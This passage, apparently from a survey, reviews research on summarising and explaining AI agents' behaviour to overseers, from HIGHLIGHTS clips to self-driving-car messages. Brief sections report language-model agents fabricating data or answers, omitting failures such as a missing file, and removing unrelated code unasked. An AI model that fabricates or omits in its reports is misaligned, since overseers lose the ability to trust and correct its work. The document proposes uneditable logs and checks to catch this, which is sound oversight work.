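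In a second study, 45 people answered questions about differences in driving style between simulated cars on a motorway, such as which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. The evidence from this study is weaker. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of cars, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. There was no significant difference for the other pair. Participants had no clear preference between the methods, and in both studies they were about equally confident with either.

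The method best suits someone choosing between products, or a regulator comparing a car's software before and after an update, but it doesn't help a passenger who has only one car available.

### Showing rare, uncertain and difficult moments

An overseer who has to decide where an agent needs supervision must see its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Sequeira and Gervasio look for several kinds of revealing moments, which they call *interestingness elements*:

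- Frequent and infrequent situations, found by counting how often the agent visits each state.
- Certain and uncertain decisions, found by checking whether the agent always does the same thing in a state.
- Low and high points, where the agent values its current state no more, or no less, than any state that it has seen follow.
- Sequences, which show the agent's most likely route from a low point to a high point.

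The formula −Σ p ln p / ln N measures uncertainty, where p is the proportion of the time the agent takes each action and N is the number of available actions. The result is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it takes all actions equally often. A car that brakes half the time, changes lane half the time and never holds its speed would score 0.63.

Counting visits does not use Q-values, so it could reveal the closed lane even if the agent wrongly considered that lane unimportant. However, if the agent's sensors could not detect cones, the closed lane would be counted as open road.

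Sequeira and Gervasio also used Frogger, with three agents that had different strengths and weaknesses. The first was well tuned. The second could detect cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river and gained only 5,000 for getting across, so it learned never to cross. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed answers from 77. Participants thought they were watching human players. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary and rated how far the players could get in the game and how much help the players needed.

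The table shows how much people's relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual results. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible difference.

| Clips in the summary | Error about how far they could get | Error about how much help they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
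| High points only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Low points only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half high points, half low points | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a low to a high point | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of frequent situations gave people an excellent idea of how far the agents could get but a poor idea of how much help they needed. Clips of infrequent situations did the reverse. A mixture of the two worked well for both questions, but a summary with all six kinds of clip did badly and left people least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people, and suggest adding short descriptions of what each clip represents.

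None of the summaries showed people what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was that it couldn't jump onto the logs. A count of its failures would not have helped, because it never died in the river in 2,000 test games. A viewer has to know what an agent should be doing to notice that it is avoiding something.

A related question is when a person should take over from an agent. Sequeira and Gervasio describe an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who showed people "critical states", where one action is much better than the others, from two agents playing the video game Pong. People then said whether they trusted each agent and when they would take control from it. Seeing the critical states led them to trust each agent about as much as its performance deserved.

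### Helping people predict what the agent will do

A person who works with an agent will meet situations that were not in the summary and will have to predict what it does in them. One way to select clips for this purpose is to start from how people generalise. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, express this as a search for the best set of examples T:

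maximise ρ( π̂(T, M), π* ), where T contains k examples

Here M is a model of how people generalise, π̂(T, M) is the policy that someone who generalises this way would infer from the examples, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Lage and colleagues consider two models of how people predict an agent's behaviour from examples. In *imitation learning*, people expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they infer the agent's goal and predict what it would do to achieve it. Suppose someone has seen the car brake for a pedestrian and change lane for cones, and must predict what it will do about a cyclist. Someone using imitation learning would expect it to brake if the cyclist seems more like the pedestrian, or change lane if the cyclist seems more like the cones. Someone using inverse reinforcement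 learning might decide that the car's goal is to avoid collisions without losing time, and expect it to overtake if the next lane is clear.

The two models require different examples. For imitators, the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever example leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states. For the other group, it adds trajectories that rule out wrong ideas about the agent's rewards.

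Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, describe a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing a patch of mud is three times its penalty for taking a step. If the robot makes a two-step detour around the mud, a viewer can infer that the mud penalty is at least that of two steps. If it then crosses a patch to avoid a four-step detour, the penalty must be no more than that of four. These two well-chosen clips narrow the penalty to between two and four steps, while ten more clips of the first kind would add nothing.

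A summary can fail if it is designed for the wrong model. In one of the simulations by Lage and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid of coloured squares. A program using inverse reinforcement learning predicted 91% of the agent's other actions from the summary designed for it, but only 20% from the summary designed for imitators. However, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that some summaries worked fairly well with both models in Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment.

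Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people on the grid and the HIV simulator. In the simulator, an agent used six blood measurements to decide whether to give a patient each of two drugs. Participants studied a summary and predicted nine more of the agent's actions. On the HIV task, they were right 45% of the time with the summary for imitators and 33% with the other summary, compared with 25% for guessing. This fits how they said they made their predictions, as 78% described a form of imitation and only one person described inverse reinforcement learning.

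On the grid, the type of summary made no difference (38% and 37%), but how people reasoned seemed to matter. Those who described inverse reinforcement learning were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation.

Even with the better HIV summary, people's predictions were wrong more than half the time, which is far too often for anyone supervising treatment. But the participants were members of the public, and Lage and colleagues had disguised the names of the disease, drugs and blood measurements. They suggest that people may imitate more in unfamiliar settings. Doctors might therefore reason differently about a sepsis agent. A team should ask a few doctors how they make their predictions before choosing the examples.

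Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, also found that some people worked out rewards. Narayan taught 39 people the policies of two simple robots. Of the 25 who had to explain their predictions, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards. They predicted better than most of the others, though they may simply have been better at the task. The main experiment tested whether correcting examples of wrong behaviour, a technique from mathematics teaching, improved people's predictions. It found no significant effect, either immediately or about a day later, but the groups were small.

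A summary can also adapt to the person watching it. Lee and colleagues estimate what the person believes about the robot's rewards, and after each demonstration or test question they give more weight to the beliefs that fit it. They choose the next demonstration to address a mistake the person is probably making. In their experiment, this reduced people's *regret* by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is how much worse the route a person predicts is than the one the robot would take, so a nearly correct answer counts as a small error. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also chooses examples based on what the user already believes. Tests take time, so Lee and colleagues' method is more realistic for training remote operators than for briefing passengers.

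### Selection methods from 2025 and 2026

*From Actions to Words* (2025), which turns summaries into text, still uses HIGHLIGHTS videos as its baseline. Newer selection methods extend the HIGHLIGHTS idea to whole runs, teams of agents and agents without Q-values.

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score a whole run instead of a single state. They multiply the usual importance score of each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over the run. They tested this on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with runs collected throughout the agent's training. The five highest-scoring runs earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. With the usual importance score, the top five earned 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps allowed, which suggests the craft hovered or wandered without landing.

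To explain the best run, the method goes back to each state, forbids the action the agent took and simulates what would have happened. This can explain why the agent took one route and not another. The method is not a good way to judge an agent before approving it, because it deliberately picks out successes. In the Frogger study, high points alone gave people a worse idea of how far the agents could get than a mixture of high and low points. Clifford F and colleagues did not test their method on people, and they say it offers less insight when every run comes from a fully trained agent, because nearly all the runs are equally good.

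Separate summaries of each agent in a team can miss how the agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a summary of a team's joint behaviour on 20 people. They answered questions about coordination better with it than with a baseline summary. They rated it slightly more complete than the baseline and similarly trustworthy and satisfying. Such a summary might help someone who supervises a fleet of vehicles or warehouse robots.

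Agents built on large language models usually have no Q-values to compare. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) instead models an agent's recorded behaviour as a simplified set of states and the transitions between them. It measures a state's importance by how much worse the model fits the records without that state. In one set of records from software engineering agents, user messages made up only 1.9% of visits, but removing them reduced the fit by 0.979 on a scale where 1 is total failure. A team that picked clips by frequency alone could easily leave them out.

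This is a different kind of importance from the one in HIGHLIGHTS. The system messages, which normally contain an agent's standing instructions, received the highest score in those records, 1.000. They may be essential to the structure of a run without being points where the agent makes a difficult choice. The measure could help an overseer understand the stages of an agent's work, but it cannot identify the decisions where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

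In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose letting users specify the behaviour they want explained. Users do this with a *behaviour measure*, which is any function that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows that behaviour. A regulator might define one as the share of journeys on which a car passes within a metre of a cyclist, then ask why the number is high. This would suit an investigator who already suspects a particular fault. Rachum and colleagues define the problem and discuss how three existing methods could be adapted to it, but have not yet built a system that produces the explanations.

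## Presenting an agent summary and letting people question it

Once a team has chosen which behaviour to show, it must decide how to show it. Video suits agents that move, because anyone who has been in traffic can understand a clip of a car braking for a pedestrian. It works poorly for agents that give advice, because a clip of sepsis software would show little more than numbers changing on a screen. A plot of the patient's blood pressure with the recommended doses marked on it would be clearer. Text works for both kinds of agent and can describe a pattern across hundreds of runs, but readers can't see for themselves whether the description is true. An interface that answers questions is most useful to someone who already has a suspicion to check.

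| Form | Time it takes | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips | As long as the clips last, since people cannot skim them | What good behaviour looks like |
| Plots | Seconds per case | What the variables mean and how to read the chart |
| Text | A minute or two | The terms in it |
| Questions and answers | Several minutes of training, then a few minutes per question | How to use the interface and what to ask |

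### Summaries written by a language model

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, an early version of *From Actions to Words*, had a language model write the summary. They tested the method on agents in small grid worlds. In one of these, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent for 50 episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task.
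2. At every step, use a simple program called a captioner to put what the agent observes and does into words. Store this with the reward so far.
3. Give the full record to the language model (GPT-4 Turbo in this case) with a description of the task and instructions for summarising the policy.
4. Generate ten summaries and measure how close each one's meaning is to the average of all ten. Keep the fifth closest, because the closest tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

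One of the agents could see only a three-by-three patch of squares. According to its summary, the agent followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects.

Six graduate students who train such agents watched two-minute videos and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. Scored the same way, the students agreed with 82% of the model's points. They all rejected its claim that one agent frequently checked for walls. The comparison is imperfect because the model had read 50 episodes and could be right about things the students' videos didn't show.

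A summary can also be accurate but misleading. According to one summary, an agent finished in 15 to 25 steps on average, with nearly the highest possible reward. The agent did average about 20 steps, but the summary left out that it failed to unlock the door in 7% of 500 test episodes, which a committee approving the agent would want to know.

Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. After watching a longer video of an agent, participants rated both kinds of summary, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. They then saw either text or video summaries of three agents and had to pick out each agent from three short recordings. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any agent, but people who had read the text were more confident in identifying one of them.

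Some participants liked the text because they felt it explained why the agent made odd turns. But the language model received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not its Q-values or neural network, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. The text may describe a policy well without faithfully explaining it.

### Questions answered with matching clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request the clips they want to see. In early trials, people typed requests in their own words, but many, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague for software to process. In the final version, users choose from drop-down menus how the clip should start, how it should end and what should change or stay the same in between. For a simulated motorway, the menus allow 30,000 queries.

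An expert first chooses the features that people can ask about, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A program then labels every recorded state with the features that apply. Suppose someone asks for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, gets clear of it at some point and ends in lane 4. The software turns this into a logical formula:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

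Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The last part therefore requires the car to reach lane 4 and stay there until the clip ends. The software reads each recording forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. In tests, this search took about a fifth of a second.

ASQ-IT needs only recordings, not Q-values, so it can find failures that HIGHLIGHTS misses. If an agent has never learned that traffic cones are dangerous, an investigator can still ask for clips that start with cones ahead. This works only if the expert included cones in the menus and the recordings contain some.

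Amitai and colleagues first tested whether the public could use the menus. They recruited 40 people, gave them about ten minutes of training and asked them to match queries with clips and written descriptions. People answered correctly about 90% of the time on four of the six questions, and did better than chance on all six. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of it, or from ignoring the condition about the middle of the clip.

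The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Four of the eight who used ASQ-IT gave exactly the right answer, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

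These groups are too small to settle which method is better, but they show how people used each one. Four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had suggested the correct trigger after seeing two example clips. Three of them then dropped it for a broader answer that was only partly right, and they couldn't ask for the clips that would have tested their idea. Most of the ASQ-IT users who found the right answer confirmed it by requesting clips with and without the suspected trigger.

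Amitai and colleagues suggest that people start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression, then use ASQ-IT to investigate. They acknowledge that the extra effort may not be worthwhile for someone who only needs a general understanding. Using both would suit a regulator or a hospital committee with hours to spend.

### Splitting the Q-value by goal

Clips show what an agent does, but not what it is trading off. *Reward decomposition* splits each Q-value into one part for each of the agent's goals. The car approaching the parked van had a Q-value of −13 for keeping its speed and −8 for slowing down. These split as follows:

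| Action | Time | Risk of hitting someone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| Slow down | −8 | 0 | −8 |

An overseer can now see that the car gave up five seconds to avoid a small chance of a terrible outcome.

To produce these numbers, engineers have to build and train the agent from the start to estimate each part separately. The agent then adds up the parts and takes the action with the highest total. The explanation is faithful in that the agent used these numbers to choose its action. The numbers can still be wrong. For example, if the agent hasn't learned that cones are dangerous, the explanation will show no risk from them.

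In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined these numbers with agent summaries. They selected moments either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random, then showed them either as video clips or as still images with bar charts of the split Q-values. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, for example whether it gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. The motorway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159.

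The bar charts helped in both studies, regardless of how the moments were selected. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random clips only in Pac-Man. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bar charts made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One agent earned eight points for speeding up and five for changing lanes. With bar charts, 55% of people ranked these correctly when the moments were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and 44% when they were random. With video alone, 26% did so with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random clips. Neither was better than guessing among the three possible answers.

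The task favoured the bar charts because it asked about what they display, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires a reward made up of meaningful parts. The sepsis agent, rewarded only if the patient survives, would have just one bar. Its designers would have to add separate rewards, such as a penalty for fluid overload, before a doctor could see any trade-off.

### Asking why the agent did not do something else

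Comparing the bars for two actions is one way to give a *contrastive explanation*, which answers why the agent did one thing rather than another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) generates such answers in words for agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer keeps only two of the parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

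Winikoff tested the answers on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six scenarios, people were less sure that the system had acted correctly when they got a full explanation than when they got none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence. The study did not test whether people could spot a mistake.

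A contrastive answer can also address the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the answer explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation. An interface can avoid this by letting people specify the alternative they have in mind.

### Several agents working together

When several robots share a job, an overseer needs to know which robot does what and in which order. This is hard if each robot records only its own actions and they have no shared clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* presents an algorithm that combines these records into a diagram. It creates one point for each task, labels it with the robots that did it, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one done by the same robot. It then removes any arrow that the others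 make redundant.

Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps lift some rubble, while robot 2 treats a casualty and then helps lift the same rubble. The diagram has arrows from the fire and the casualty to the rubble, but none between the fire and the casualty. An overseer can see that both tasks came before the lifting, and that the records don't show which came first.

The system can also answer questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. It uses "must" for conditions whose order is clear and "may" for the rest. For example, it might answer that the fire must be out before the robots lift the rubble, and that a third robot may need to clear the road first. "Must" can overstate the evidence, because a task that happened to come first in every simulated run may not be necessary.

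The 20 people who tested the combined summary averaged 4.25 correct answers out of six with it and 3.1 when they saw each robot's behaviour separately. In a second study, 21 people used answers to the three types of question to predict what robots would do. They did significantly better on all three types when the answers included the uncertain conditions.

The second study involved only four robots and four tasks, and the method may work less well for larger teams. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which is too many to be useful. With nine rescue robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so there was no typical plan to show.

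### Runs of language-model agents

A run by an agent built on a language model is a log of text and *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to do things like search the web, edit a file or make a payment. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, identify twelve communication problems with these agents:

- Five concern what the user needs to learn from the agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it has caused and whether it has achieved the goal.
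- Three concern what the agent needs to learn from the user: the goal, the user's preferences and what to do differently next time.
- Four apply throughout: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, how to make that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give and which past interactions to take into account.

People often cannot verify an agent's work from the final product alone. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that fixes a programming bug but also removes an unrelated feature. Another agent draws charts, sometimes with data from an online service and sometimes with data it generates from memory. A user could not tell from the chart where the data came from.

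Showing people everything can give them more detail than they want. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of an assistant that makes a plan and then carries it out, most comments were positive, but some participants found the plans too detailed.

The right amount of detail matters even more when the user is driving. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested how an in-car assistant should report its progress. In one task, the driver asks it to navigate to an address that a Mr Bergheim emailed and to add a fast-charging stop if the battery will fall below 10%. One version of the assistant acknowledged the request, then stayed silent until it finished. The other announced its plan and its results along the way, such as finding Lukas Bergheim in the driver's contacts.

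The 45 participants sat in a model car and tried both versions. In half the tasks, they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane. With progress reports, they felt the assistant was much faster, by about one standard deviation. Their ratings of the experience rose by 0.54 standard deviations and their trust by 0.38, while the effort they reported fell by 0.26. In interviews, people said they wanted detailed reports at first and shorter ones once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests.

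Progress reports could also help a driver catch a mistake early, such as the assistant choosing the wrong Mr Bergheim. But the study measured people's impressions, not whether they noticed errors. The participants steered by clicking a mouse, so the results are weak evidence about distraction on a real road.

### Why an agent's own report can mislead

The easiest way to summarise a long run is to ask the agent what it did, but its report may not match the log, because a language model writes the report in the same way as any other text. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and Andre, 2026) found that in-car agents often made up information to satisfy users' requests in tasks designed to test for this.

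Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Suppose an agent adds up a ward's antibiotic doses for April from 30 daily files, but one file is missing. The agent might report, "The total for April is 412 doses." That figure is too low if the ward gave any antibiotics on the missing day, but nothing in the report would make a pharmacist suspect it.

### Linking each statement to the record

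A practical remedy is to link every statement in a summary to the recorded events that support it. The software that runs the agent should keep this record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The antibiotics report would then look like this:

| Statement | Recorded events |
|---|---|
| Read 29 daily files | 1–16 and 18–30 |
| Could not find the file for 17 April | 17 |
| Counted 412 doses over 29 days | 31 |

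Links help people catch false statements, but an agent could still leave out the second row. A separate program should search the record for failed tool calls, deleted files, payments and other important events, and list any that the summary doesn't mention. The pharmacist could check that list first instead of opening every link.

The links should lead to what the tools returned rather than to the agent's own notes, because the notes can't confirm that what the agent wrote is accurate.

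The same approach works for statements about a whole policy, though one example is not enough. A clip of a car braking for a pedestrian does not show that it always does so. A better summary would include a count, for example that the car braked in 212 of 214 encounters, and link to the two exceptions. A search tool like ASQ-IT could help find them. Similarly, Admoni and colleagues propose that when a language model writes the summary, each pattern in the text should come with recorded examples. They expect this to reduce made-up claims, but have not yet tested it.

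## Explaining a self-driving car to the people inside it

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the passenger, who has no responsibility for the driving, from the "auxiliary driver", who can take part in it. A passenger in a robotaxi and the driver of a partly automated car may both feel the car brake beside a parked van, but only the driver can do anything about it.

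SAE, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels according to how much the driver has to do. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*, a warning to resume driving. Robotaxis, at Level 4, drive themselves, but only in certain areas and conditions.

Drivers have very little time to take over from a self-driving car. In a simulator experiment at TU Delft, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have collided with something ahead. At 100 km/h, that is about 195 metres. The drivers were doing a memory task, so they first had to turn their attention back to the road. Passengers don't have to take over, so their explanation can often wait until the car has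 stopped.

Most adults know enough about roads to judge the reason for a single manoeuvre. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Did My Car Say?* that ordinary people can spot a wrong explanation of driving more easily than one of a medical diagnosis. But few passengers or drivers know much about the car's sensors or software.

The clearest difference between a Level 2 driver and a robotaxi passenger is that the driver is responsible for noticing and correcting the car's mistakes. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) argue that explanations matter for safety when a car has to hand over control, but mainly serve trust and comfort in a fully automated car. But explanations also matter for safety in today's robotaxis, because a passenger may still have to call for help or get out.

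| | Passenger | Driver of a partly automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | How the car usually behaves, where it may get stuck, how to call for help and get out | What the car cannot handle, whether it always gives a warning, practice at taking over |
| During the drive | A short reason for anything surprising, and what will happen next | What the car has detected, and the danger that requires a takeover |
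| After an incident | What happened, whether anyone is hurt, what to do now | What the car missed, and when to expect the same mistake |

### What passengers ask

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, collected passengers' questions directly. They showed 17 people six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen and told them the car was driving itself. Two videos showed an uneventful drive, two a near-crash and two a crash. After each video, participants could type questions to the car. A hidden researcher answered them using experts' notes on the video.

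The participants asked more than 300 questions, which fell into five categories:

| Aim of the question | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" "Did you record their license number?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Testing a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
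| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| Learning about the surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" "Are your sensors working?" |

People had few questions, if any, about the uneventful drives. When they did ask about a drive, they tended to follow each main question with three or four more. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether the car could have used the right lane instead, and whether it had been going too slowly.

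A car could answer some of these questions easily, for example by looking up the speed limit on its map. Others are harder because they involve several systems, and most explanation methods cover only one AI model at a time. A question about rain and braking concerns the sensors, the planning software and the brakes.

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of videos. Four of the six showed a crash or near-crash, so questions about injuries and damage would be much rarer on real journeys. The footage also came from a study of human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from those of a self-driving car.

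### A written account compared with answers to questions

In a second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people understand what had happened. They divided 83 people into four groups and showed each person videos of three crashes and three near-crashes. One group saw only the videos. Another also read an account of each event, written from the car's point of view. A third could question a language model that had the experts' notes, and the fourth got both the account and the model. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test on the events.

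| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.74 |
| Video and questions | 58.33 |
| Video and written account | 65.07 |
| Video, written account and questions | 65.07 |

The written account clearly helped. Being able to ask questions made no significant difference to the scores, with or without the account. One likely reason is that passengers won't ask about a pedestrian they haven't noticed. Only 42% of the questions from the group without an account were about the event in the video.

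The researchers used the same expert notes for the test and the written account, so the test favoured that account. Even so, the result suggests that after a serious event, a car should give a brief account and then take questions.

The language model answered 95% of questions about the events correctly. On more general questions about self-driving cars, it was right only 61% of the time in the group without the account and 48% in the group with it. The study used a version of GPT-3 in 2023, and current models contain far more knowledge. But they still need accurate information about the particular car, and passengers can't easily check the models' answers.

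### What happens when the explanation is wrong

A message from a car can cover what the car is doing, why, or both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo and colleagues, 2015) compared these options for drivers and called the first kind of information "how". According to Kaufman and colleagues, the drivers performed more safely when they had both, but they preferred to hear only the reason. A company that chose its messages by drivers' preferences would therefore have left out information that made them safer.

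Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when these messages are wrong. They recruited 232 people to watch simulated drives online. Each person saw nine situations three times, and the car drove identically and correctly every time. Only the message changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, people received one of these:

- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
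- **Wrong about why:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong about what and why:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

People gave these average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Accurate | Wrong about why | Wrong about what and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

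Comfort fell by 24% when the car's message gave the wrong reason and by 41% when it also gave the wrong action. When people had to choose between relying on the car and taking control, they relied on the car 37% of the time with accurate messages, 24% with a wrong reason and 16% when both the reason and the action were wrong.

Kaufman and colleagues did not expect confidence in the driving to fall, since the driving never changed. They think people see a car's explanations and its driving as connected. This can be sensible, because a car that announces a cyclist when there is a pedestrian may have misidentified the pedestrian, and the same mistake could matter next time. Confidence fell by almost another half point when the announced action would have caused a crash.

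An error in the message is evidence of a problem with the car if the message reports what the car actually detected. If separate software writes a plausible description afterwards, the error may affect only the description. Passengers cannot tell these apart, so an unreliable explanation system can make them distrust a car that drives well. Fluent explanations could also keep passengers from noticing bad driving, but this experiment did not test that.

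Kaufman and colleagues recommend that companies use explanations only if they are confident the explanations are accurate, and that they make the "what" reliable before the "why". This advice is reasonable, but the experiment had no version without messages, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than no message. Participants also saw the same drive three times, which may have made the errors more obvious than they would be on a real journey.

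### Explaining by purpose or by mechanism

A car can give different kinds of true reason for the same action. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated scenes viewed from above. In one scene, the car turns right and stops at a crossing. The researchers asked for three kinds of explanation:

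- **Purpose:** why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal. For example, it stopped to keep the pedestrians safe.
- **Mechanism:** what influenced the car. For example, two pedestrians were waiting to cross.
- **Counterfactual:** what change to the scene would have made the car act differently. For example, it could have sped up if there had been no pedestrians.

Another 382 people rated the explanations. They rated those about purpose or mechanism slightly higher than the counterfactual ones, even after the researchers controlled for length and complexity. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation conveyed the car's goals or intentions, whichever kind of explanation the researchers had asked for. The results were the same whether the writers thought a person or a computer was driving.

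Of the 986 explanations in the three categories, 73% contained at least two kinds of reason. A message for the passenger beside the parked van could also combine two, the purpose and the relevant circumstance: "Slowing down so the car can stop if someone steps out from behind the van."

These ratings measured how good an explanation seemed, so they do not show that explaining a car's purpose helps people predict what it will do. People also rated how well each explanation let them judge when to trust the car, and these ratings varied very little with the kind of explanation the writers had been asked for. The writers also had to guess the car's purpose from a video. A car's own message about its purpose is faithful only if its software actually weighed the risk of someone stepping out.

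The low ratings for counterfactuals are not evidence against contrastive explanations, because the purpose question itself asked why the car had chosen one action over another. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which answers to "why not" questions improved people's understanding of a self-driving car the most.

### Takeover requests and failures without a warning

Even a good explanation can be too long for a driver. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches roadworks in the leftmost lane. The car issues either a general message, "Please take over", or one that adds information about the danger. The extra information could save the driver from searching the road for the problem. But the car travels 28 metres during each additional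 second of speech, so the message should name the danger and leave the rest until later.

The car must also detect that something is wrong before it can ask the driver to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied *silent failures*, in which a Level 2 car misses a hazard and gives no warning. In a simulator, 48 drivers each experienced six such failures, including one in which a pedestrian walked out from behind a parked vehicle.

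Some drivers had no extra information. Others saw one of three displays projected onto their view of the road:

1. Coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected.
2. A green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds.
3. Both the boxes and the line.

When the car failed, the display either had no box around the hazard or showed the green line running straight through it. The display was still a faithful explanation of the car's behavior, so the driver could find the mistake by comparing the display with the road.

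Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7. Showing the planned path increased trust in the car by 15.5 points on a scale from 0 to 91, and the combined display increased it by 20.8. This is worrying because the car had just failed in every event the drivers were rating, so the added trust may encourage over-reliance.

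Overall, drivers took over successfully in about 86% of the failures. The displays had no significant direct effect on takeover success, but statistical modelling suggested that they helped indirectly by making drivers more aware of the situation. However, drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a crash may remember being more alert than they were.

Only 12 drivers used each display, and they had practised dealing with a silent failure beforehand. Ordinary drivers might go months without one and stop checking the boxes. The car also cannot mark a pedestrian hidden by a parked van with a box until its sensors detect the person. Drivers had about one second less to spare when they took over for hazards that began out of sight.

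### What robotaxis tell their riders now

Robotaxi riders receive a lot of information, but often not what they need when something goes wrong. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China who had used Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide, and took 22 rides themselves. The apps typically show an estimated fare and the approaching car's route and arrival time. Screens inside the car show the route and the time remaining, and the car warns riders about surrounding traffic before they get out.

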